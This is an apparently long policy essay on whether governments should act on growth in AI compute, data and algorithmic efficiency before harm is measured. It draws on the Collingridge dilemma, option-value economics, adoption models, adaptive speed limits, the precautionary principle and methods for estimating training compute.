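# When governments should act on growth in AI compute, data and algorithms before harm is measured

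## Why early control of a technology is easier but less informed

The Collingridge dilemma is that a government can change a technology most easily in its first years, when nobody knows much about its effects, but by the time the effects are clear, the technology is hard to change. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Governments now face a version of it with artificial intelligence (AI). They can track the growth of the resources that go into AI systems, and some have already tied legal duties to those resources, but much of the harm that people fear from AI has not yet appeared or is hard to measure.

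### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge wrote that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know that it has or will have them and can change the technology to avoid them (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. People can change a technology early on, before they know what to change, but by the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

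His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but it could not have foreseen smog or the harm from leaded petrol. Today the damage is well known, but changing cars is slow and expensive. Croy attributes this to technologies coming to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds a political reason. Firms and users acquire an interest in keeping a technology as it is, so a government that regulates late faces opponents it would not have faced earlier.

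Collingridge did not think that better forecasting could solve this. He advised making decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to undo. Genus and Stirling point out that later writers mostly neglect his other advice, such as keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. AI has so far developed in the opposite direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review by more than 100 experts, notes that a small number of models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can spread to all of them.

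Croy found a weakness in Collingridge's advice to keep technology easy to correct. Doing so costs money, and deciding how much to spend requires at least a rough idea of how bad the mistakes will be, but Collingridge had ruled out such estimates. Nobody in 1908, for example, could have priced the monitoring of air pollution. Croy thinks predictability is a matter of degree, and that the effects of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. He seems to be right, and this matters for AI because people know a good deal about some of its effects and almost nothing about others.

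Regulators have also done better since 1980 than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that they have done well where a technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar. A new engine, for example, still emits gases that chemists understand. They have also done well with nuclear power and civil aviation, where the risks are hard to calculate but arise in a limited number of facilities or in highly standardised equipment, under competent operators. They have struggled with technologies that have vague boundaries and whose effects depend on how people use them, a group in which the article includes artificial intelligence.

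### Slow harm and sudden accidents

A slow, diffuse risk is one whose harm builds up gradually, spreads over many people and is hard to trace to one cause. A bus crash, by contrast, happens at a known time, harms people who can be counted, and usually has a cause that investigators can find. The spread of drug-resistant bacteria is an example of a slow, diffuse risk. The Swedish Defence University's *Imagining the consequences of creeping crises* (2021) lists it among the slow-acting threats that can become acute crises if nobody deals with them in time. Each needless course of antibiotics adds a little resistance, and when a patient later dies of an infection that the drugs used to cure, no one can trace the death to a particular prescription.

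Slow harm can be large. The reactor fire at Chernobyl in 1986 killed about 35 people within a short time, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives a projection of about 4,000 further early deaths from cancer. The same article gives an estimate of 13,200 deaths from the pollution of coal-fired power stations in the United States in 2010 alone, more than three times the Chernobyl total, though Chernobyl is better known. Slow harm can also lead to abrupt change. Nursimulu (2015), in *Governance of Slow-developing Catastrophic Risks*, describes risks that are barely noticeable at first but may tip a whole system into a different state.

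After a sudden accident, a regulator has a site to inspect, an operator to question and a public that wants an answer soon. Slow harm provides none of these, and government departments are not well organised to deal with it. *The twilight zone between crisis and risk management*, a commentary in Encompass, describes two separate groups of officials. Risk managers handle threats that they can define and whose odds they know, and they work without urgency because nothing has happened yet. Crisis managers work with great urgency and great uncertainty after something has happened. A threat that grows a little every year fits neither job. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, call such a threat a creeping crisis and consider it even harder to manage than to define.

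The coal figures show that a government can act without a disaster to prompt it. The estimated toll was 23,600 in 2004, and tighter controls cut it by 44 per cent in six years. But by then regulators knew how coal smoke harms people, and statisticians could estimate the harm.

Little equivalent knowledge exists for AI. Bengio and colleagues, who used evidence published before December 2025, report early signs that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking, but say that researchers have trouble telling a short-term adjustment from a lasting change. They found no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. If 1,000 firms each hire nine juniors in a year when they would have hired ten, there are 1,000 fewer jobs, but no firm has dismissed anyone and no one has grounds to complain. An economist who notices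 the drop must still separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates and many other causes. Bengio and colleagues also observe that firms have less reason to prevent this kind of harm because it appears late and affects other people.

### The three inputs of AI

Developers make AI systems from compute, data and algorithms. Unlike the harms, these inputs exist before a system reaches the public.

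Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI systems, supplied by specialised chips in data centres. Engineers count it in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The largest training runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a hundred million billion billion operations, according to figures that Bengio and colleagues reproduce. More training compute lets a developer build a larger model and train it on more data, which improves performance across many tasks. Developers can also use compute after training, by letting the finished model work through intermediate steps before it answers. This inference compute has brought large gains in mathematics and programming.

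Data is the text, images and other material from which a model learns. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's internal connections to reduce its mistakes on billions or trillions of examples. More examples give the model more patterns to learn. The content of the examples also matters. Researchers have shown that filtering the training data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats.

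Algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into a working model. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, so a given level of performance takes less compute. If a model once needed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and methods become four times as efficient, a developer can match it with 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or use the original amount to train a better model. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example. OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and it does better on a range of tests.

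Governments can spot a new AI system early because its developer needs chips long before the public uses the system. The developer first orders the chips and finds a data centre with enough electricity. The first stage of training, which uses the most computation, then occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Testing and release follow, and only then do millions of people start using the system in their daily work, where slow harm can begin to build. A government that monitors chips therefore sees signs of a new system years before one that monitors the labour market.

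Governments can't observe compute, data and algorithms equally well. Data centres are large, expensive and hard to hide, and companies announce them. Meta made public plans to spend 65 billion dollars, and OpenAI 500 billion. In this one respect AI resembles nuclear power, which has a small number of big sites. Training data is harder to observe because companies usually limit what they disclose about it, partly to protect trade secrets. A better algorithm may be only a change in a company's private code, and outsiders learn of it when a new model achieves more with fewer resources.

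### An input is a proxy for harm

A proxy is a quantity that people measure because they cannot yet measure the one they care about. Growth in compute, data or algorithmic efficiency is a proxy for harm from AI. A government can learn from it that developers are putting more into their systems, but not whether anyone is worse off.

Total harm equals the amount of an activity multiplied by the harm each unit does. If people drive twice as many miles in cars that emit half as much per mile, pollution stays the same, and an official who looked only at mileage would raise a false alarm. If mileage and emissions per mile both doubled, pollution would quadruple, but the official would see only a doubling. Chemists can measure harm per unit for exhaust gases, but nobody has a comparable figure for a FLOP, and that figure would depend on what people did with the model.

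Growth in AI inputs can fail to predict harm for several reasons. More compute improves average performance fairly steadily, but particular abilities sometimes appear without warning. Models became sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, and researchers still disagree about how predictable such jumps are. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how a system behaves in use. They cite a study of language models that researchers had adjusted to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their test scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. A count of training compute would probably not have distinguished the two either.

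AI use also varies by country. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10 per cent. People's exposure to a given model therefore depends on where they live, even though the model's training compute is the same everywhere.

Fast growth in AI compute, data and algorithms is a good reason to look harder for harm and prepare for it. But it is very weak evidence that harm is already occurring, so a burdensome restriction needs further justification.

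### Slow law and scarce evidence

Even a government that reads the inputs correctly needs time to act. Governments make law more slowly than developers change technology, which is known as the pacing problem. Bengio and colleagues write that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Suppose that some ability of AI systems doubles every six months and a law takes three years. The ability would double six times before the law took effect, reaching 64 times its level when drafting began.

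Slow parliaments are only part of the reason governments fall behind new technology. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, point out that developers know more about their products than officials do and can pay far higher salaries, which draws talent away from government. Interest groups also lobby to keep arrangements that benefit them. To keep up, a government has to anticipate a technology's effects, but as Collingridge argued, these are hard to predict early on.

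The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI capabilities change quickly but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act too early risk "entrenching ineffective interventions", or even harmful ones, but waiting for conclusive data "can leave society vulnerable". The report does not favor either course and makes no policy recommendations.

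In 1980, Collingridge worried that technologies become hard to change. Rules become entrenched too, once companies have organised themselves around them and officials have built careers on enforcing them. They can also go out of date while still in force. For example, some governments impose duties based on the compute used to train a model, but developers have since learned to make models more capable by using more compute after training.

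Waiting does not always produce the missing evidence. Bengio and colleagues attribute the dilemma partly to gaps in science, which research may close, and partly to facts that developers know but do not publish, such as what data they used and which safety problems they met. Waiting would not make developers publish private test results, though a duty to disclose them might. People also do not interpret weak evidence neutrally while they wait. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters's argument that when nobody is sure how large a catch a fish stock can bear, political pressure favours the optimistic estimate and fishermen take too much. Companies that profit from AI could exert the same pressure, though the fisheries case does not prove that they will succeed.

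### The decisions in order

A government considering action on AI inputs has to decide first whether to wait. The benefit of waiting is what economists call option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. But harm may build up in the meantime, and the choice may not stay open.

How much time a government has to act depends on how fast the inputs grow, how long it takes to get from the start of a harm to a working rule against it, and how soon the capability spreads to so many actors that no small group can restrain it. If a working rule takes four years and the capability spreads that widely in three, a government that waits for measured harm before it starts will be a year late, even if its evidence is good.

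It makes sense for the government to choose a response only after that. It could keep watching, prepare powers and staff for later use, or restrict something now. Preparation and restriction both need a trigger, which is a fact officials can observe that brings a duty into force. The best-known example is a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a legal duty applies. Officials must also be able to check whether a developer has reached the trigger. For compute, they need to know where the chips are and what their owners run on them.

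## Weighing the cost of waiting against the value of learning

Option value matters when a step is hard to reverse and useful information may arrive before anyone has to take it. Scaling up an AI technology and regulating it can both be such steps, so option value can count for or against early action.

### Lasting damage and sunk costs

The idea comes from the economics of conservation. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows what it is worth untouched. An owner who leaves a valley alone this year can still build on it next year, but if he builds now and then learns that people valued the valley more than he thought, he cannot restore it. Leaving it alone is therefore worth more than one would estimate from a simple forecast. Arrow and Fisher called this extra value quasi-option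 value. It equals the value of postponing development when one expects to learn, minus the value of postponing it when one does not. Even someone who is indifferent to risk should count it. Claude Henry published much the same result in 1974 and called it the irreversibility effect.

Economists first proved the irreversibility effect for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise in proportion to the investment. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, extends it to more cases but finds that it fails when people care very strongly about keeping their consumption steady from one period to the next.

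Regulation can also be irreversible. A power company that installs scrubbers to clean its smoke cannot get the money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, concluded that ordinary cost-benefit analysis overlooks both the sunk cost of a rule, which makes it recommend rules too soon, and the permanence of the damage, which makes it recommend them too late. Pommeret and Prieur, in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, likewise describe two opposing effects. With AI, the sunk cost might come from redesigning a data centre to satisfy a rule, or from abandoning a useful product.

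Neither force is always stronger. Pindyck cites a model by Charles Kolstad in which society decides how much to pollute before it learns how harmful the pollution is. If the government can drop its policy without loss, the prospect of faster learning is a reason to pollute less now. If part of the policy's cost can't be recovered, that prospect can be a reason to pollute either more or less.

Pindyck also worked out how much a sunk cost should delay a rule. In his model, the damage from each unit of pollution changes unpredictably from year to year, and the government can pay once to end emissions for good. Under an ordinary analysis, the government should pay as soon as the expected damage from one more unit of emissions equals the cost of preventing it. Under uncertainty, it should wait until the damage is γ/(γ − 1) times that threshold. If the damage has no trend, γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²),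 where r is the discount rate and σ is the typical size of the yearly change in damage. With r at 4 per cent and σ at 20 per cent, γ is 2, so the damage must reach twice the ordinary threshold. With σ at 10 per cent, it must reach about 1.4 times the threshold.

This is a good argument against expensive rules based on thin evidence. It has less force against a cheap rule, such as a duty to report, because little money is sunk. It also assumes that damage grows in proportion to pollution. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) points out that damage may instead be barely noticeable until pollution crosses an unknown threshold, and then become severe. That possibility favours acting earlier and more firmly.

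### A worked example

Suppose an AI technology has a 10 per cent chance of proving harmful. If society scales it up now, society gains 5 units of benefit immediately. If the technology is safe, society gains another 10 units later. If it is harmful, society gains nothing more and suffers 100 units of irreversible harm. Society can instead wait, giving up the first 5 units and deciding later.

"Waiting" here means holding the technology back, which requires a rule unless developers hold back voluntarily. A government that delays regulation while companies expand has in effect chosen to scale up now.

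| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Scale up now | 5 + (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 100) | 4 |
| Wait, learn the truth, scale up only if safe | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Wait, learn nothing, scale up anyway | (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 100) | −1 |
| Wait, learn nothing, never scale up | no gain, no harm | 0 |

Scaling up now is worth 4, while waiting is worth 0 without learning and 9 with it. Someone who expected to learn the truth would therefore wait, but someone who overlooked learning would scale up. The quasi-option value is the difference between the two values of waiting, which is 9.

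Waiting rarely guarantees an answer. If the chance of getting one is p, waiting is worth 9p, because without an answer society does best to leave the technology alone, which is worth 0. Scaling up now is worth 4, so waiting is better only if p is more than 4/9, or about 44 per cent. A government that wants to hold a technology back for a year should therefore be able to say what it expects to learn in that time, and how.

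If society can instead withdraw the technology once harm appears, and the harm has reached only 10 by then, scaling up now is worth 5 + 9 − 1 = 13. That is better than waiting, even if waiting is certain to reveal the truth. The two choices break even when the harm before withdrawal is 50. If officials noticed the harm only after it had reached 60, scaling up would be worth 8 and waiting would again be better, even if engineers could switch the system off in an afternoon. Whether a technology is reversible therefore depends on how soon people detect the harm as well as how easily they can remove the technology.

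The same calculation can include the sunk cost of regulation. If holding the technology back costs 6 in unrecoverable money, waiting with full learning is worth only 3. Scaling up now is worth 4 in the irreversible case, so it is the better choice.

For a company that collects all the gains but would bear only a tenth of the harm, scaling up an irreversible technology is worth 5 + 9 − 1 = 13, against 9 for waiting. The company will go ahead even though society would do better to wait. This is the usual economic case for regulation, and it applies even if the company is careful and well informed.

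### When learning comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, turned this kind of reasoning into a model of a whole economy. Every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. They suggest schools as an example, because once pupils use language models everywhere, it may be impossible to end the practice even if it clearly harms their learning.

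The results depend on two assumptions. The first is that society learns simply because time passes. Each year without a disaster makes a disaster less likely, at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. The second is that damage is proportional to the technology's productivity, so a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it.

A sector should switch to the new technology when its immediate gain in output exceeds its expected loss. The expected loss is the currently estimated probability that a disaster will ever come, multiplied by the yearly rate at which it would arrive, the chance that the sector could not switch back, and the value of everything the sector would then lose. As the estimated probability of disaster falls, sectors with little potential for harm switch first and more dangerous ones follow. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up later.

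In their numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20 per cent. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half the sectors that have switched to the new technology cannot go back to the old one. The harm ranges from one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that one is coming falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. If the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year and the old one by 2 per cent, the best path of adoption takes about 40 years to reach every sector. If the new technology grows by 3.8 per cent a year, it takes almost 60 years.

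It can be best to adopt a better technology more slowly, because faster growth raises the potential loss from a disaster as well as the gain from switching. Take a sector in the middle of the range, where harm would be three times output, after 35 years. At the slower growth rate, the new technology produces 23 per cent more than the old one. The yearly chance of a disaster that traps the sector is about 0.1 per cent, but the loss would be worth about 226 years of the old technology's output. The gain and expected loss are roughly equal, so the sector should switch at about that time. At the faster growth rate, the gain rises to 88 per cent, but the loss rises to more than 1,900 years of output, because the damage grows almost as fast as the 4 per cent discount rate reduces its present value. The expected loss then exceeds the gain, so the sector should keep waiting.

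Acemoglu and Lensman give a second reason. When a technology will be worth a great deal for a very long time, starting a few years late loses only a small part of its total value. Their result applies only after some critical date. In the same example, under their formula, the faster-growing technology enters its first sectors after about 9 years and the slower one after about 18, because a large gain soon justifies some risk in the safest sectors. The faster technology then takes longer to reach the dangerous ones.

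Companies in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. Disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A tax set separately for each sector would correct both mistakes, but the government would need detailed knowledge of the damage in each one. In the model, the government can also improve on no regulation with a cruder rule that bars the technology from the sectors with the largest potential harm until the risk has fallen, and leaves the others free to choose.

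The figures of 40 and 60 years assume that a trapped sector suffers growing damage forever and that nobody finds a repair, so they are not a timetable for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that faster adoption can be best if regulation or something else prevents misuse, and that their parameter values are very uncertain. The order of adoption seems more likely to hold, with harmless uses first and uses that are dangerous and hard to reverse last.

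### When learning comes from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changed the assumption about learning and came to nearly the opposite recommendation. In his model, people can discover harm only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely. If AI is harmful and half the economy adopts it, there is a 50 per cent chance of finding out within the period. He calls the alternative, in which testing or the passage of time reveals harm without any use, "lab learning", and says Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay assumes it.

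His model has two periods. In each, AI brings a benefit in proportion to its use and, if it is harmful, larger damage. Let the benefit of full use be 1 and the damage 4, and let results in the second period count 0.9 times as much as those in the first. Without learning, a planner should adopt AI if the chance of harm is below 25 per cent and avoid it otherwise.

Take a pessimistic planner who puts the chance of harm at 28 per cent. Full use in the first period loses 0.12 on average. But it also reveals the truth, so in the second period the planner can keep a safe technology and drop a harmful one. That is worth 0.72 × 0.9, or about 0.65, which makes adoption worthwhile overall. The planner accepts a small expected loss now as the price of information. On these numbers full adoption pays as long as the chance of harm is below about 39 per cent. (Gans's January 2024 draft prints a formula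 that would put the limit higher, but it has a sign error, and the payoffs in his own proof give 39.)

If adoption is irreversible, learning from use has a drawback, because any part of the economy that adopts AI in the first period must keep it in the second. The table shows how much of the economy should adopt AI in the first period under Gans's model, using the same numbers. The optimist puts the chance of harm at 20 per cent and the pessimist at 28. If the harm is real, the laboratory would find it half the time.

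| How the planner learns | Optimist, reversible | Optimist, irreversible | Pessimist, reversible | Pessimist, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| From use | 100% | 69% | 100% | 42% |
| In the laboratory | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Learning from use makes the pessimist more willing to adopt, whether or not adoption is reversible. It makes the optimist more cautious if adoption is irreversible, because there is now a benefit to holding part of the economy back until the results come in. Laboratory learning never speeds up adoption, and it leads the optimist to postpone an irreversible step entirely. So the two models differ mainly in where they assume knowledge comes from. In the worked example above, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society can learn what it needs to know by waiting, while Gans assumes that it learns nothing that way.

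Each assumption holds for some AI harms. Gans thinks that laboratory tests work well when a product behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as drugs and building materials mostly do, and less well when its effects depend on how people respond. A school trial might show that AI makes assessment harder and pupils less motivated, but miss new ways of learning that develop over several years. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but change people's behaviour after release. But laboratory tests can show whether a model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen, and this should be found out before the model is released.

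A limited trial can also reveal harm before everyone uses the technology. If a product harms one user in 1,000, a trial with 3,000 people has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one person it harms. Releasing it to 300 million people would raise that chance by only five percentage points and would harm about 300,000 of them. Gans's assumption that the chance of discovery rises in proportion to adoption therefore makes rapid release look more informative than it often is. The assumption is more reasonable for harms that exist only at scale, such as a fall in hiring across an occupation, because no trial can reproduce them.

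Slow, diffuse risks are awkward for both models, because both count a lack of reported harm as evidence of safety. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely someone was to notice the harm. Suppose that the chance of harm is 20 per cent and a year passes without bad news. If a real harm had a 50 per cent chance of coming to light in that year, the chance of harm falls to 11 per cent. If it had only a 5 per cent chance, the chance of harm falls to 19 per cent, and the government has learned almost nothing. When harm is that hard to detect, fast adoption is a poor experiment, because people grow dependent on the technology before the results arrive. But delay is no better unless somebody uses the time to develop ways of detecting the harm.

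Gans also considers spending to reduce the damage, for example on cyber-security or on support for people who lose their jobs. If a harm would do less damage, a government has less need to learn about it before allowing a technology to spread. A later paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024), compares restrictions imposed in advance with liability for harm that occurs. Liability does better in many of his scenarios, because it makes companies take possible harm into account without requiring the government to guess which technology is dangerous. Liability suits harms with an identifiable victim and cause, which slow, diffuse risks seldom have.

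### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. A company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it down later. Information comes from the scale of the technology and from the passage of time, and the two can interact, as when a side effect appears only after several years of wide use. The company knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, either because other people bear part of the harm or because it would receive an unusually large share of the gains.

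The regulator could respond with taxes, a fixed ceiling or many other rules. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may grow in each period. The regulator revises the cap as evidence arrives, and the company can do as it likes below the cap without paying anything. The regulator might allow 100 units of scale this year, then raise the cap to 200 next year if the evidence is good or keep it at 100 if the evidence is bad.

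The regulator sets the cap to follow the path she would choose for scaling up the technology if she controlled it herself and had only her own information. She doesn't need to know what the company knows or how reckless it is.

Their first theorem is that no other rule gives a better worst-case guarantee than the cap. If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no rule can do better than the path she would choose herself, so no rule can guarantee a better result than that. The cap guarantees a result at least as good. A company that wants to go faster has to stop at the limit. A company that goes slower does so because it has seen bad news or wants to be able to react to bad news later, and because the company is more willing to take risks than society is, those reasons ought to deter society too. The company's private knowledge can therefore make the result better than the regulator's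 own plan, but not worse.

In their second theorem, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, among the rules with the best guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit would never give the regulator a reason to switch rules partway through, provided the technology has a finite number of possible levels. Under any of the others, she would at some point find a replacement that did at least as well whatever the company was like, and sometimes better. A company that foresaw the switch might also adjust its behaviour to influence it. The result is useful to governments because they cannot bind their successors.

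The model also covers the argument that going slowly gives time for safety research and new institutions. In this version, a harmful technology has some chance of becoming safe in each period, and that chance may be lower the further the technology has spread. An adaptive speed limit is still the best rule, though the cap will be different.

The model leaves out much of what makes the problem hard for a real government. It treats a technology as either good or bad, but the same AI system can help both a doctor and a fraudster. It includes only one company and no rival country, so nobody can move a project abroad to escape the cap or overtake a developer that obeys it. The regulator in the model can also measure the technology's scale exactly and enforce the cap perfectly. A regulator of AI would have to choose what to measure, and a cap on training compute would in effect loosen whenever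 algorithms became more efficient.

The theorems identify a good kind of limit, but they don't show that AI needs a binding one today. The cap could be so high that no company ever reached it. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the cap should be and who should decide. In June 2026 they wrote that the 2023 call for a pause in training the largest models looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and further scaling had taught people a great deal.

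### The precautionary principle

All these models require a probability of harm, and for many effects of AI nobody has a credible one. The precautionary principle is the best-known advice for such cases, but its versions recommend very different things.

The cost-weighing form of the precautionary principle appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It states that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Officials still have to show that a measure is worth its cost. The strong form appears in the Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners issued in 1998. It calls for precaution even where science has not fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out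 the activity.

The two forms lead to different decisions when the risk is small. If the chance of harm in the worked example were 0.1 per cent instead of 10 per cent, scaling up now would be worth 5 + 9.99 − 0.1, or almost 15. Under the strong form, the developer would still have to prove that the technology is safe. If the developer never could, society would give up a gain of about 15 to avoid an expected harm of 0.1. Under the cost-weighing form, the technology would go ahead, perhaps with some cheap monitoring.

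Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made a more basic objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Regulation carries risks too, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids both regulating and not regulating. Long drug trials keep dangerous medicines off the market, but some patients die waiting for good ones. A rule that held back AI could likewise delay a useful medical tool. Sunstein thinks people who believe the strong form gives clear guidance are usually considering only some of the risks.

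Defenders of precaution reply that a society can learn from many small mistakes and make up the losses elsewhere, but cannot do so after a catastrophe that it does not survive or cannot repair. Sunstein accepts much of this and has defended narrower principles for catastrophic and irreversible harm. The worked example supports him up to a point. If the harm were 10,000 instead of 100, scaling up now would be a bad bet at any probability above about 0.15 per cent, and society should hold back even if it expected to learn nothing. But nobody can tell a 0.1 per cent chance from a 0.2 per cent chance for a technology without precedent. Pindyck has the same difficulty with climate policy. He agrees that an unknown tipping point favours precaution, but asks how much precaution it justifies, and whether countries should cut their emissions to the level of 1930.

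Another case for early action doesn't depend on catastrophe. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that the case for strong intervention may weaken with time even as the evidence improves. Closing borders, for example, does the most good at the start of a pandemic, when officials know least. By the time they know more, the disease may have spread too far for closure to help. Kolt and colleagues think AI could behave similarly where it spreads quickly and many other systems depend on it.

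A numerical example illustrates this argument. Suppose that companies are already scaling up an AI technology with a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 100, and that a safety rule would cost 4, none of it recoverable. If the rule would prevent all the harm when adopted now, acting now has an expected net gain of 0.1 × 100 − 4 = 6. The government could instead study the problem for a year, learn whether the technology is harmful, and adopt the rule only if it is. Studying first would be worth 0.1 × (100 − 4) = 9.6 if the rule still worked fully by then, but only 0.1 × (50 − 4) = 4.6 if so many people already depended on the technology that the rule could prevent only half the harm. Studying first is therefore better only if the later rule can still prevent more than 64 per cent of the harm.

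## Measuring growth in compute, data and algorithmic efficiency

If a government studies an AI technology for a year before regulating it, the technology will grow in that time by an amount that depends on the growth of compute, data and algorithmic efficiency. Many of the public figures for these trends come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute founded in 2021. It estimates them from company accounts, technical papers, satellite images and news reports. It publishes its methods, but a mistake in them would affect much of the public debate.

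### The compute behind one model

Researchers can estimate a language model's training compute from how many parameters it has (the numbers that training adjusts) and how many tokens it is trained on (words or pieces of words). For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. For a model with 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> parameters and 1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> training tokens, that gives 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP).

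Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count toward the total. If a tenth were active in this example, the total would fall to 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

The formula is a rule of thumb. Epoch AI's methods guide, *Estimation*, includes a layer-by-layer count of 7.0 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP for the 2017 model that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The formula gives about 9.5 × 10<sup>18</sup>, a third more, mainly because almost 30 per cent of that model's parameters are in lookup tables, which require no arithmetic. Such tables make up a much smaller share of a large modern model.

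The other method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that they achieve in practice. In large training runs, utilisation is usually 30 to 50 per cent, because chips have to wait for data from memory and from one another. Suppose a developer trains a model for 65 days on 16,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, about that of Nvidia's H100. At 40 per cent utilisation, the total is again 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. It would be 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> at 30 per cent and 4.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> at 50 per cent, so uncertainty about utilisation usually changes this estimate by no more than a quarter in either direction.

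Developers usually leave out some of the details needed to calculate training compute, so Epoch AI gives each of its estimates a 90 per cent interval. The interval covers values within a factor of 3 of the estimate if the developer has reported the main details, a factor of 10 if the researchers had to assume more, and a factor of 31 for the most speculative estimates. The estimate for GPT-4 is in the last group because it rests on second-hand reports about OpenAI's chips and training time. For an estimate of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in that group, the interval runs from about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

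When even the hardware is unknown, researchers can estimate a model's compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute they know. Using that estimate to study how compute affects test scores would be circular, because the estimate is based on test scores.

There are hardly any public estimates of training compute for the closed models of 2026, whose parameters the developers keep private. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the parameters, tokens, chips or training time that either method needs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that its data on closed frontier models is limited after early 2025. The largest figure Epoch AI gives for a training run is about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. If the largest runs had grown fivefold a year since then, one in November 2026 would have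 used about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Outsiders can't confirm that without the developer's help or a law that requires disclosure.

### Growth in training compute

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90 per cent interval is fourfold to sixfold a year. Growth at these rates could multiply compute by between 64 and 216 over three years. Because little is known about recent closed models, the estimate is better evidence about the years up to early 2025 than about 2026.

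The growth has come from using more chips at once, from better chips and from longer training. Epoch AI estimates that training time has increased 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months. For example, a competitor who starts later can use better chips and methods. At that rate, training runs for frontier models would reach nine months around 2027. If training time then stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.4). Developers could make up the difference by buying more chips.

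### Counting chips and data centres

Chips differ so much in speed that a simple count is misleading. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These speeds come from specification sheets, and real performance can differ.

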